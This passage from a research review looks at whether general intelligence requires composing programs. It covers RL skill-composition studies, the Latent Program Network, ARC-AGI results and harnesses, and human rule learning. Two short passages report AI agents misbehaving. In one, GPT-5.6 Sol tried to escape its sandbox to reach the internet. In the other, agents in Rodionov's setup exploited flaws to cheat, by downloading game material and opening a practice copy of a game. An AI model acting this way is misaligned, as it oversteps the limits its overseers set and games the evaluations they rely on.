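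The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that knew basic Countdown arithmetic solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After practice on string functions alone, it solved 35%. A model that had practiced combining string functions but didn't know the arithmetic failed completely.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees to separate composition from writing longer answers. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles that needed tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees that grow mostly to the right. Accuracy depended on both the number of parts and how they fitted together.

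Other experiments vary the order of learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on chains of one to eight. Reinforcement learning improved results on single functions and helped much more with unseen combinations than with familiar ones, so the models had separated the chains into individual functions as well as extending them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

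A similar method works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

### Whether the ability was already there

Reinforcement learning might only make a model use an ability it already had. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) supports this view. The researchers trained versions of a small Qwen model to do arithmetic in a system of eleven relabeled numbers. Some versions learned only to work forward from the start or only backward from the result, and another learned to do either at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models trained on only one algorithm leveled off at about 50% to 60%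 accuracy. The model trained on both reached at least 95%, mainly because that single network learned to select the algorithm suited to each problem.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried chains of three to five problems. If the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer ones. Without those examples, the training produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but their model practiced on pairs, which it may sometimes have solved by chance, whereas a model that starts with chains of three may never earn its first reward.

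Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also attribute composition to the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. In their tests with puzzle-solving operations, a handful of examples without shortcuts was enough, while ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to longer programs. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, instead found that reinforcement learning generalized better than imitation, and that models trained by imitation relied too heavily on combinations that were frequent in their training data.

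*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar of 20 symbols, so the researchers knew everything in its training data and could check every step it wrote. Each rule of the grammar replaces a string with a single symbol, or a single symbol with a string. The model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts.

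For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". Combining them gives a direct step from "bae" to "a", which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro. The original training data contained no macros. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single rules, and macros began to spread after about 5,000 rounds. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier, so it had built something like DreamCoder's library in its weights.

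On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning also led to many attempted shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. This method trains the model to imitate every step of a successful solution, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

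The earlier training still mattered, because macros became common only if the original data contained runs of shrinking steps. A model that saw about as many of these steps, but more scattered, did much worse. This suggests a way to reconcile the conflicting results, since reinforcement learning may be able to build new procedures if the model has already seen fragments of them in use.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, by having it simplify logic circuits. The model learned macros that worked with new variable names. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a macro for removing a part that is always false, which training had never demonstrated or required.

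In all these experiments, the weights changed during training and then stayed fixed during the test. The models could still handle combinations they had not practiced, which Chollet's database could not do. But people chose the functions and rewarded the right answers, and the tests did not require the models to discover unfamiliar parts.

### Intermediate steps inside the model

Most of these models wrote out their reasoning. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied what happens when a model has to answer immediately. One task was to give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title, which takes two steps, from book to author and from author to year.

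Models could often recall both facts but not combine them. The largest Llama 3 model failed 39% of the combinations for which it could do each step separately, compared with 72% for the smallest. Models that can reason in writing before answering did better. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, failed 18%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the successful cases with the logit lens, a method that translates the numbers in a middle layer into the words they most resemble. When a 3-billion-weight Llama model gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, no sign of the director appeared, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year.

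Whether the model computed the intermediate step was only weakly related to its accuracy and depended more on how it represented the task. The model tended to skip the step if roughly the same shift in its embedding space led from every input to the right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats well-represented relationships as primitives and composes the rest.

A single network can therefore use both methods, sometimes on problems with the same structure. The logit lens could miss an intermediate value stored in another form, although a second decoding method and direct interventions gave similar results. The experiment also used relationships that may have appeared together in the training data, so it doesn't show which method works better on new combinations.

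### The Latent Program Network

The Latent Program Network is harder to classify, because it searches for a program at run time without writing code or changing its weights. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) introduced it for tasks that give a few input-output examples and a new input. Bonnet works at Ndea, a laboratory that Chollet co-founded.

An encoder turns each example into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the first guess at the program. A decoder takes the vector and an input and produces an output. The system then adjusts the vector so that the decoder gives the known outputs a higher probability. Each step of this search is

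z ← z + α · ∇ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where z is the vector, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, and α sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing z increases the sum fastest. When the search ends, the decoder applies the best vector it found to the new input.

In a simple test, the system had to paste a 4×4 pattern, different for each task, into a black grid at a marked point. The best version got 8.6% of tasks right using the encoder's initial output and 99.5% after 100 search steps. Trying 250 vectors at random instead gave 10.2%. On patterns unlike those in training, search raised accuracy from 0% to 88%. A comparison network that read the examples directly and did no search stayed at 0%, and test-time training reached at most 1.8%.

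Macfarlane and Bonnet also trained a larger version, whose programs were vectors of 256 numbers, on ARC-AGI puzzles. On puzzles unlike those in training, search raised its accuracy from 7.75% to 15.5%, about the same as the best result for test-time training.

The vector counts as a program in the broad sense if the decoder is its interpreter, and the system finds it at run time. The search can reach vectors that the encoder never produced, so it is more than retrieval. A network with fixed weights therefore need not be a static database.

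It is less clear that the system composes programs. In the pattern test, every task uses the same procedure and only the pattern differs, so the search only has to identify the pattern and never has to combine steps. ARC-AGI puzzles do require different procedures, and the gains there were much smaller. Macfarlane and Bonnet attribute the weaker results to the narrow range of programs in training, and they leave discrete programs, which might make composition easier, to future work. A more direct test would be to train the network on two operations separately, then give it examples of one followed by the other and see whether the search finds a vector that performs both.

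## What tests on unfamiliar puzzles show

The ARC-AGI tests offer some of the most direct evidence on whether a system needs to make programs, because every puzzle follows a rule the solver has not seen. Chollet published the first version in 2019. Since 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit he cofounded, has run the tests and a yearly competition based on them. Some entrants write a program for each puzzle, while others train a network to predict the answer directly.

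### How a puzzle works

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and its output, and a new input. The solver has to infer the rule from the pairs and produce the missing output. It gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. In the following made-up example, each number stands for a color and 0 is black.

```
Example 1           Example 2           New input
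0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 5    5 5 5      0 0 0
3 0 0 -> 3 3 3      0 0 0 -> 0 0 0      0 0 0 -> ?
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 7 0
```

The rule is that a colored cell fills its row. A short Python program carries it out:

```
def solve(grid):
    return [[max(row)] * len(row) for row in grid]
```

The program fills each row with the largest number in that row. The row 3 0 0 becomes 3 3 3, and a row of zeros stays the same. The solver can run the program on both examples before answering. The program reproduces both outputs, so the solver applies it to the new input and gets 7 7 7 in the bottom row. A program that fills each row with its leftmost color would also pass this check, but it would turn 3 5 0 into 3 3 3 instead of 5 5 5.

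A direct-prediction network reads all the numbers as one sequence of tokens and predicts the nine numbers of the answer. It may have learned from training on other puzzles that single cells often grow into lines, and may therefore give a high probability to six zeros followed by three sevens. It doesn't have to produce a rule that could be run on another grid, so there is no rule to test on the examples.

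Small errors also matter more for such a network. If it gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve 91% of puzzles with nine cells but only about 0.01% of puzzles with 30 × 30 cells. In practice the errors are not independent, and a system can catch them indirectly. For example, it can rotate or recolor all the grids in a puzzle, answer each version, undo the changes and choose the most common answer.

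ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. On average, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, the newer test measures the ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways.

### Writing programs and predicting outputs

Program search did better than language models at first. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, report that the winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, scored 19% by brute-force search through programs, while the language model GPT-3 scored 0%.

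In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and testing them on the examples. GPT-4o scored about 5% without this method, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Writing programs was not the only advantage, because the method also gave the model thousands of attempts and a way to tell which were promising. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal gain required multiplying that number again. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. They point out that people consider only a few solutions and check them in their heads.

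Wen-Ding Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 by training networks with the same architecture on the same artificial puzzles, some to write a Python program and others to predict the output grid. The two kinds of network solved different puzzles. Those that wrote programs were better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while those that predicted outputs were better at puzzles that required fuzzier visual judgments. Using both worked better than either alone.

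In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called ARC-AGI's unbeaten status strong evidence that AI needed new ideas. That same month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles, so the format was familiar even though the rules were new. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored no more than about 3%.

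### Test-time training and the Tiny Recursive Model

Neural networks that predict outputs took the top three places in the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA researchers won with 24.03%, using a 4-billion-weight language model that they had trained further for the task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the second-place team scored 16.53% with a network that repeatedly revises its answer, and the third scored 12.64% with test-time training.

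Test-time training turns one puzzle into many exercises. In a typical version, the system hides the output of one example and trains the network to predict it from the others, doing this for each example in turn. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of the puzzle, so a puzzle with three examples yields 24 exercises, and swapping colors yields many more. The network then predicts the output for the new input. The system usually restores the network's original weights before the next puzzle.

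The Tiny Recursive Model, whose creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the 2025 prize for the best paper, predicts outputs with a much smaller network. It has about 7 million weights, less than a five-hundredth as many as the NVIDIA team's model. ARC Prize gives its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a current answer y and a list of working numbers z. For an input x, it repeats two kinds of update with the same network f:

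z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z)

Training pushes each revised answer toward the correct grid. The model doesn't write any code, but it scored only a few points lower on ARC-AGI-1 than SOAR, the runner-up for the paper prize. SOAR uses a language model to write and improve programs, then trains that language model on records of its own searches. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1.

These results make it hard to argue that a solver needs explicit code, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it must make programs in the broad sense. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that scored about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model. Vakde trained it from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own embedding, a learned list of numbers that the network adds to its input.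 The Tiny Recursive Model uses puzzle embeddings too. Since the other weights are the same for every puzzle, one could call the embedding a program and the network its interpreter, as with the vectors in the Latent Program Network.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a system that uses no neural network and searches for programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the NVIDIA team's network, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, seven points above the network's winning score in 2025. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the two approaches are good at different puzzles.

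ARC Prize (2025) described many of that year's methods as "refinement loops", which repeatedly improve a candidate solution using feedback. The candidate can be code, a description in ordinary language or, as in test-time training, a set of weights. On this view, the methods all adapt during the task, and writing explicit code is one of several ways to do that.

### The 2026 prize results

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

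*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry in which several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids in each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a similar commercial system from the company Poetiq, which has GPT-5.2 write code for each task, then runs the code, checks it and fixes errors.

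The rise in scores since 2025 can't all be attributed to program-writing. Frieder's system runs a language model with 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as the 2025 winner's, compressed to fit the competition's hardware. One submission also used weights that Frieder had trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the 2025 winner, so a high score doesn't require a large language model.

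### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The games are similar to the eleventh game in the opening example, except that the player has no points as a guide and finds out only whether a level is complete or lost.

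The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the system takes to complete each level compared with first-time human players. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets less credit than one that takes 20. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

In ARC-AGI-3, thinking and running programs do not count as actions, so a system that writes an accurate simulator of a game can try thousands of moves in it without lowering its score. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether a system can build and use a simulator, but it also gives program-writing an advantage that it may not have when computation is expensive or time is short.

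When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Solving every game doesn't mean scoring 100%, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept others hidden for official testing. The public games are easier, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

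### Schema

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that has a language model write a program to simulate each game. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Schema works roughly as follows:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties it needs to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
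3. It compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far in the game, and revises the program if they disagree.
4. It uses the program to plan a series of actions, carries them out, and revises the program or the plan if something unexpected happens.

Comparing the simulator with the game's history gives it a score, but can't show whether the model is right about what counts as winning.

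OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. A combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. However, Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol with Schema at its second-highest reasoning setting, then used the highest setting to repeat every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which could only raise the total.

The official harness had also put Sol at a disadvantage. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record became too long, the harness dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarized the conversation when the conversation grew too long. These changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, even though Sol was not told to write a simulator.

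Another test let models write programs without telling them to. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) reports that the developer Jeremy Berman put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding environment, with a command for taking actions and a log of past events. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, compared with an official score of 30.2%. It wrote 269 programs, totaling about 12,700 lines, and discarded them after each game. Writing code also cost less than reasoning through every move, because the model could run the same function thousands of times.

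Opus 5 wrote a parser to turn the raw grid into objects for all 25 games. It wrote a search function for 23 games and built a working simulator for only nine. Run-time programs were evidently useful in every game, but in most games the model didn't need the kind of complete simulator that Schema requires.

Berman's harness and the others allow a rough comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 games:

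| Harness | Main differences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Brief notes and a shortened history | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | Keeps earlier reasoning and summarizes long histories | 38.3% |
| Berman | Coding environment with files and a log | 73.7% |
| Schema | Builds a simulator, tests it and plans with it; repeats weak games | 95.35% |

The steps in this table do not isolate the effects of single features. Moving from OpenAI's settings to Berman's coding environment adds files as well as code, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. Sol also tried to leave the sandbox and reach the internet in seven of Berman's 25 sessions, although the sandbox had no internet connection.

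Some successful systems put less emphasis on simulators. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that records everything in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. It cites research in which this method scored about as well as Schema and another specialized harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. ARC Prize noted that only one of the three winning entries for the competition's first milestone prize, held partway through 2026, had its model write code, while the others only chose actions. Tufa Labs, which made the code-writing entry, also found that its engineers' handmade tools hurt performance.

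### Astra's symbolic notes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves their reasoning and summarizes long conversations. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

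Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Faisal reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

Memory seems to explain much of the difference. With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra already scored 98.4% at medium effort. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

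The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them specially for the test. He acknowledges that testing companies' models with different settings can make the comparison unequal, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

Astra's notes contained something close to a program. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning actions. In one game with a rotating hub and parts of variable length, it recorded the hub's orientation and each part's length, and worked out exactly which controls performed which operations.

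The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates them. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He regrets that so little is known about how the system works.

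Marcus's reading reasonably describes the notes, but Astra would not need a separate symbolic component to use them, since a network with fixed weights can follow rules it has written as text. The memory features ARC Prize describes do not include a tool for running code. If Astra had no such tool, its results show that a strong model can complete these games without executing code, using programs only in the broad sense.

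Alternatively, the notes may mostly record what the network had already worked out and would have used anyway. Researchers could check this by making a rule in the notes false. If Astra then planned its moves according to the false rule, the written program would be guiding its behavior. If its moves stayed the same, the notes would be closer to a commentary.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Every game is new, but developers know in advance that each will have a grid, a short list of actions and rules based on simple concepts such as objects and counting. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

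### Separating program-writing from the rest of the harness

Harnesses differ in memory, computation and retries as well as in whether the model writes programs. An ablation, an experiment that removes one feature and keeps the others the same, could isolate the effect of writing code. The same model would play the same hidden games with the same memory, number of attempts and computing budget, but in one version it could run code it wrote and in the other it could only write notes. This would measure the value of explicit code but not of programs in the broad sense, because the notes could still contain procedures for the model to follow.

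A related experiment by Sergey Rodionov builds on an agent described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). The agent writes a simulator in Python, checks it against past observations and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%, but this result did not show which of its features had helped.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent. The textual version had to keep a written description of how the game works. The executable version also had to maintain a simulator and a planning program. The simplification version added regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules. The verification version added fixed templates and tools for replaying every recorded move, and required the simulator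 to reproduce each resulting grid exactly.

Each version played every public game once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the more thorough "xhigh". The scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
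| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a simulator did not help by itself. The textual version averaged 51.5% over the four rows, and the executable version averaged 49.8%. The verification version scored highest in every row and averaged 58.3%, but it used substantially more computation. Its lead over the textual version ranged from about 2 to 13 points, whereas switching the textual version from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised that version's score by 25 to 32 points.

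Maintaining a simulator takes effort that could go into solving the level, and planning with an inaccurate simulator can mislead the agent. Checking predictions against the record catches some wrong rules, which may be why the simulator helped more consistently in the version with verification. But that version also received templates and tools that the others did not, so we can't attribute its lead to the checks alone.

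All four versions could write and run Python, so the experiment does not test the effect of removing code altogether. The textual agent could use short programs for analysis and planning, but it was not required to keep a lasting, executable model of the game. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit from writing programs at run time, provided that a capable agent can decide for itself when to write them, as Opus 5 did in Berman's test.

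Small differences between versions could also be due to chance, because each version played every game only once. In Rodionov's earlier experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 49.77% on one game where the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 9.11%. Cheating is another possible source of error. While developing that agent, Rodionov found that some agents had exploited flaws in the setup. One apparently downloaded material about a game from the internet, and another seems to have opened a second copy of a game to practice on. Simpler agents were more likely to cheat, which could have hidden a real advantage of the more structured ones. Rodionov closed the known loopholes before collecting the published results.

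In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification version completed every public level at both the xhigh and maximum settings, scoring about 99%. At the maximum setting, the textual version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. At least on these games, then, a sufficiently capable model could succeed without being required to build and check a simulator. However, Sol came out after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on the hidden ones.

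## Whether people think by composing programs

People can also complete all the ARC-AGI-3 games, and they are the usual example of general intelligence, although Goldfeder and colleagues dispute that people are generally intelligent. If people complete the games without composing programs, general intelligence doesn't require composing them. If people do compose programs, the claim passes an important test, but a different kind of mind might still work differently.

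People run programs in the sense that they can follow steps they are given, such as a recipe or the procedure for adding numbers in Levesque's Book B. The dispute is mostly about what happens when nobody supplies the steps.

### A programming language in the head

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an internal "language of thought", which combines simple ideas into complex ones by rules. The idea of lifting, for example, might combine CAUSE, GO and UP. In recent versions of the theory, the internal language resembles a programming language, and learning means finding a program that explains one's observations.

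*The Child as Hacker*, by Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi, compares children to hackers, in the old sense of people who enjoy improving code in many ways. Its main example is addition. A child who has just learned to add finds 2 + 5 by counting out two fingers, then five more, then all seven, which makes fourteen counts. Older children often start from the larger number and say "six, seven", which takes only two counts. Many discover this method without being taught.

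Rule and colleagues write the methods as code and show how a few edits could lead from one to the next. Keeping a running total while raising the fingers reduces the fourteen counts to seven. Starting from the first number instead of counting up to it leaves five, and putting the larger number first leaves two. Eventually the child remembers the answer and no longer counts.

This sequence is partly a reconstruction, because researchers disagree about how often children go through the stage of counting on from the first number. Children also keep their old methods and choose among them from one problem to the next, so they select programs as well as revise them.

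The example also shows a weakness in simpler versions of the theory, in which learners look for the shortest program that fits the evidence. Counting everything is a short program that always gives the right answer, so such a learner would have no reason to improve it. Children seem to care about how fast a program runs and how much memory it uses, too. Rule and colleagues call their hypotheses about how children revise their mental programs "largely untested".

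### Step-by-step thought in a parallel brain

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, propose that the brain, whose billions of neurons work at once, also carries out instructions one at a time. Their theory uses "productions", rules that each consist of a condition and an action. Groups of neurons that represent different productions gather evidence in parallel, and the first group to reach a threshold triggers its action. The action changes what is in working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment, and this change influences which production is selected next. Working memory thus serves as a Turing machine's tape, and each step takes roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds.

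Some mental operations seem to run one at a time. When people try to do two simple tasks at once, the second is delayed even if it uses a different sense and a different response. In one experiment, monkeys had to trace a curve to a colored marker and then find a disc of the same color. Activity in the visual cortex marked out the curve after about 192 milliseconds and the disc after about 435.

But the steps can overlap. People who have to add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5 seem to begin the comparison before they finish the addition, whereas an ordinary computer program would finish the addition first.

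In 2011 the theory was mostly conceptual. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) then presented a model network that could assign a value to a variable, retrieve it later and check whether two variables had the same value. It demonstrated the network on simplified arithmetic and on problems about stacking blocks. The model makes it plausible that neurons could run simple programs. It is harder to say how a brain learns a new sequence of productions, or whether it can run one program inside another. Zylberberg and colleagues had listed both as open questions.

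### Learning rules from examples

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with six computer models on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. On each trial, a participant saw a list, predicted what the rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. About 16 people attempted each rule, which had eleven trials.

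Some rules were easy, such as repeating every number, which turns [9, 2] into [9, 9, 2, 2]. Others looked arbitrary, such as one that turned [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] into [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]. A program for this rule keeps the first seven numbers, removes the sixth, replaces the fourth with a 4, and swaps the first and third. About half the participants never learned it, but the rest usually needed only three to five examples.

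The 389 people in the analysis got 52% of answers right on average, from 4% on the hardest rule to 87% on the easiest. They had to type whole lists, so guessing at random would almost never work. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and those with significant academic or professional experience averaged 53%. The researchers excluded 106 other participants who finished too quickly, gave the same answer too often or got fewer than ten answers right. Excluding them might have inflated the scores, but a replication that excluded only one person gave similar results.

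The researchers' own model, MPL (MetaProgram Learner), searches for meta-programs that build and revise task programs. It has ordinary primitives, such as taking the first number in a list, and "metaprimitives", which operate on programs. One metaprimitive, MemorizeAll, turns each example into a rule that covers only that example. Another, AntiUnify, compares similar rules, keeps what they have in common and puts variables where they differ.

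Suppose MPL is also given an example in which the arbitrary-looking rule turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. Both outputs have a 4 in fourth place, so AntiUnify keeps it. In both examples, the first number of the output is the third number of the input, so the same variable goes in both places. Repeating this for the other positions gives almost the whole rule. The only mistake is that the new rule requires a 2 in the input's fourth place, because both inputs happen to have one there. A third example with a different number in that place would remove the requirement. The meta-program has two main steps, even though the program it produces is complicated.

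The other models had no metaprimitives. Fleet made random changes to programs and tended to keep those that helped. Enumerate listed programs from the shortest up, and Metagol searched for logical rules that satisfied the examples. RobustFill used a neural network to propose programs, and Codex, an early OpenAI language model for code, wrote Python.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and Fleet both performed about as well as people. Enumerate, Metagol and RobustFill did no better than people at the 25th percentile, and Codex learned about as many rules as those people. With only 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many rules as before. On a fixed set of examples, MPL found better explanations on average after 5,000 steps than Fleet did after five million.

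The smaller budget is more realistic for a person. The median participant took 14.7 seconds to answer, and three quarters took less than 30. Thirty seconds is enough time for about 3,000 to 6,000 mental steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but for at most 60 if each takes half a second or more. Even with 20 steps per trial, MPL's learning rate stayed within the range of human performance.

Fleet and MPL can express the same programs, so the metaprimitives must explain much of the difference in speed. Fleet could also find the answers given enough time, so the result supports a practical need for good ways of making programs. But Rule and colleagues chose metaprimitives that suit lists, and most of their 100 rules emphasize the kinds of reasoning that MPL can use. MPL's advantage might have been smaller on a different set of tasks.

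MPL also fails at some rules that people find fairly easy. It got no answers right on twelve of the rules, all of which involved recursion, where a program calls itself. These included finding the largest number in a list, summing the list and reversing it, and people averaged well above 50% on each of those three. People must therefore have methods that MPL lacks. The comparison with Codex is also out of date, because Codex could give only one short reply per trial, and today's language models write much better code and can test it.

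Children who have not learned any formal algorithms can also work out patterns. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (Pitt, Leib and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 141 children aged 3 to 13 in the United States and among the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In the first experiment, children watched someone sort colored balls into bins, then continued the sequence without instructions or feedback.

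The researchers tested how rule-like each child's response was by hiding one move at a time and having several models predict it from the child's other moves. One model searched for short programs, and the rest used only the frequencies of single moves, pairs or triplets. Among children who had not yet mastered counting, the best programs predicted the hidden move 90% of the time. The program model was the best predictor for 95 of the 97 children in this experiment, and it also did better than the other models among the 21 children who had never been to school.

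In the second experiment, 43 Tsimane' children saw a short row of colored shapes and made a "sibling" for it out of different shapes, sometimes in a longer row or with an additional kind of shape, so copying would not work. Forty-five percent of their rows exactly matched an answer the researchers had defined as correct. Most of the others were closer to a correct answer than chance would explain.

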